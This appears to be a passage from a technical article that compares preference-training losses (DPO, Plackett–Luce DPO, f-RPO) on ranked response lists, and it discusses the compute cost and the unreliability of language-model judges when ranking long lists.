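| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
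| Plackett–Luce DPO | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.483 |

Plackett–Luce DPO beat pairwise DPO at every model size, but the gains were small, and for the 1.5B model the difference was about the size of the standard errors. For the 0.5B model, switching from pairs to the full Plackett–Luce likelihood accounts for only about a fifth of the improvement from pairwise DPO to the best f-RPO version. The rest comes from changing the kind of loss, so it isn't evidence that longer rankings help.

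Even the best score for the 0.5B model is low for this test. Before filtering, the weak model's response ranked 4.64 out of 5 on average. Always ranking that response last and ordering the other four at random would give a correlation of about 0.41. All the trained 0.5B and 1.5B models scored far below that, and the 7B model scored above it before any preference training.

All methods in the comparison ran for the same number of optimisation steps. At each step, the ranking methods used 16 rankings of five responses and DPO used 160 pairs. Sixteen rankings of five contain 160 pairs, so the amount of preference data per step was the same. If the trainer processed each pair separately, though, DPO handled 320 responses per step and the ranking methods only 80. Plackett–Luce DPO would then have achieved its small improvement with a quarter of the computation.

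Haldar and colleagues also varied the number of ranked responses when training the 1.5B model. As lists grew, both Plackett–Luce DPO and the total-variation version of f-RPO improved in overall correlation and identified the best response more often. Longer lists also give the model more text to learn from, so these results don't show whether using the extra responses for new prompts instead would have helped more.

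When GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models, f-RPO's advantage varied widely. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total-variation version won 81% of comparisons, against 57% for Plackett–Luce DPO and 59% for the Mallows version of RCPO. For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 55%, 49% and 51%. These win rates are not adjusted for length.

### The cost of computing with longer lists

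Each additional response must be generated and processed during training. A trainer can process each response once and reuse its score for all the pairs, as OpenAI did with its reward model, so this computation grows in proportion to n. RCPO's training times grew at roughly that rate.

Longer lists can also require more memory. With responses of up to 1,536 tokens, a list of five contains up to 7,680 tokens, and a list of twenty up to 30,720. Under the Plackett–Luce loss, the update for one response depends on the scores of others, so the trainer must either keep the intermediate results for the whole list in memory or process the responses twice, first to get the scores and then to compute the updates one at a time. The f-RPO loss requires neither because each response has a separate term.

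Filtering wastes responses that have already been generated. Haldar and colleagues discarded 1,575 complete lists of five responses each. A longer list would be more likely to fail the same test, because it has more neighbouring pairs and their scores are usually closer together.

### The judge's work

A reward model that scores responses separately needs n evaluations to rank n responses. A judge who compares two responses at a time needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to cover every pair, or at most about n log2 n to sort them. For 100 responses, comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, and sorting takes at most about 660.

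*LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) calls comparing all pairs impractical for human experts and uses language models instead. Each expert at the neutron facility it considers reviews up to nine research proposals, and nine proposals make 36 pairs.

Sorting saves comparisons by assuming that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that language models often violate this assumption, and cites evidence that they do so more when items are close in quality. A sorting procedure may never have the judge compare A and C, so it can produce a ranking without revealing the contradiction. The ranking may then depend on which pairs the judge compared.

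Sorting also produces less information per comparison than separate judgments. Guaranteeing a complete order of eight responses takes at least 16 comparisons, but in the equal-weight case the ranking provides only as much information as 10.6 independent comparisons. Sixteen people who each compared one pair, with the pairs spread evenly over the same eight responses, would provide more information, but they would have to read 32 responses in total instead of eight. Long rankings therefore make most sense when reading takes more effort than comparing.

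A judge can avoid separate comparisons by ranking the whole list at once, but language models do this unreliably when the list is long. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, needed rankings of 100 political statements from 100 simulated voters. When asked for a complete ranking in one answer, even the most capable models often returned degenerate rankings, such as the statements in the order the prompt listed them or in reverse.

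Sorting by pairs would have used about 33 million tokens, or $8.25, for each set of 100 voters. The 180 sets in the full experiment would have cost $1,485. Chooi and colleagues instead tested two cheaper methods with GPT-5-mini. In the first, the model picked the best and worst remaining statements in each of five rounds. In the second, it scored all the statements, and the scores determined the order. The times below include retries after invalid answers and assume that each voter's requests run one after another.

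| Method | Reasoning effort | Different rankings among 100 voters | Correlation with order in prompt | Seconds per ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | Minimal | 79 | 0.03 | 43 |
| Best and worst | Low | 98 | 0.04 | 63 |
| Best and worst | Medium | 100 | 0.03 | about 150 |
| Scoring | Minimal | 99 | −0.13 | 16 |
| Scoring | Low | 100 | −0.99 | 16 |
| Scoring | Medium | 98 | −0.95 | about 30 |

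With low effort, scoring gave every voter a different ranking, but nearly all were close to the reverse of the prompt order, a problem that counting distinct rankings would have missed. The correlation with prompt order was much weaker at minimal effort, so more reasoning didn't help. Chooi and colleagues chose the best-and-worst method with low effort. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with those from medium effort, so its results also depended on how long the model reasoned.

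*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) also found that a language model chose better items when it worked through smaller batches than when it ranked everything at once. Some of the full lists were too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at one time.

These failures involve much longer lists than most preference data contains. A model that can't rank 100 statements may still rank nine responses well. OpenAI's agreement rate for people combines lists of different lengths, so it can't show whether agreement falls as lists get longer. A developer could test this by giving judges the same responses in lists of different lengths and recording how long each ranking takes and how often judges agree on each pair.
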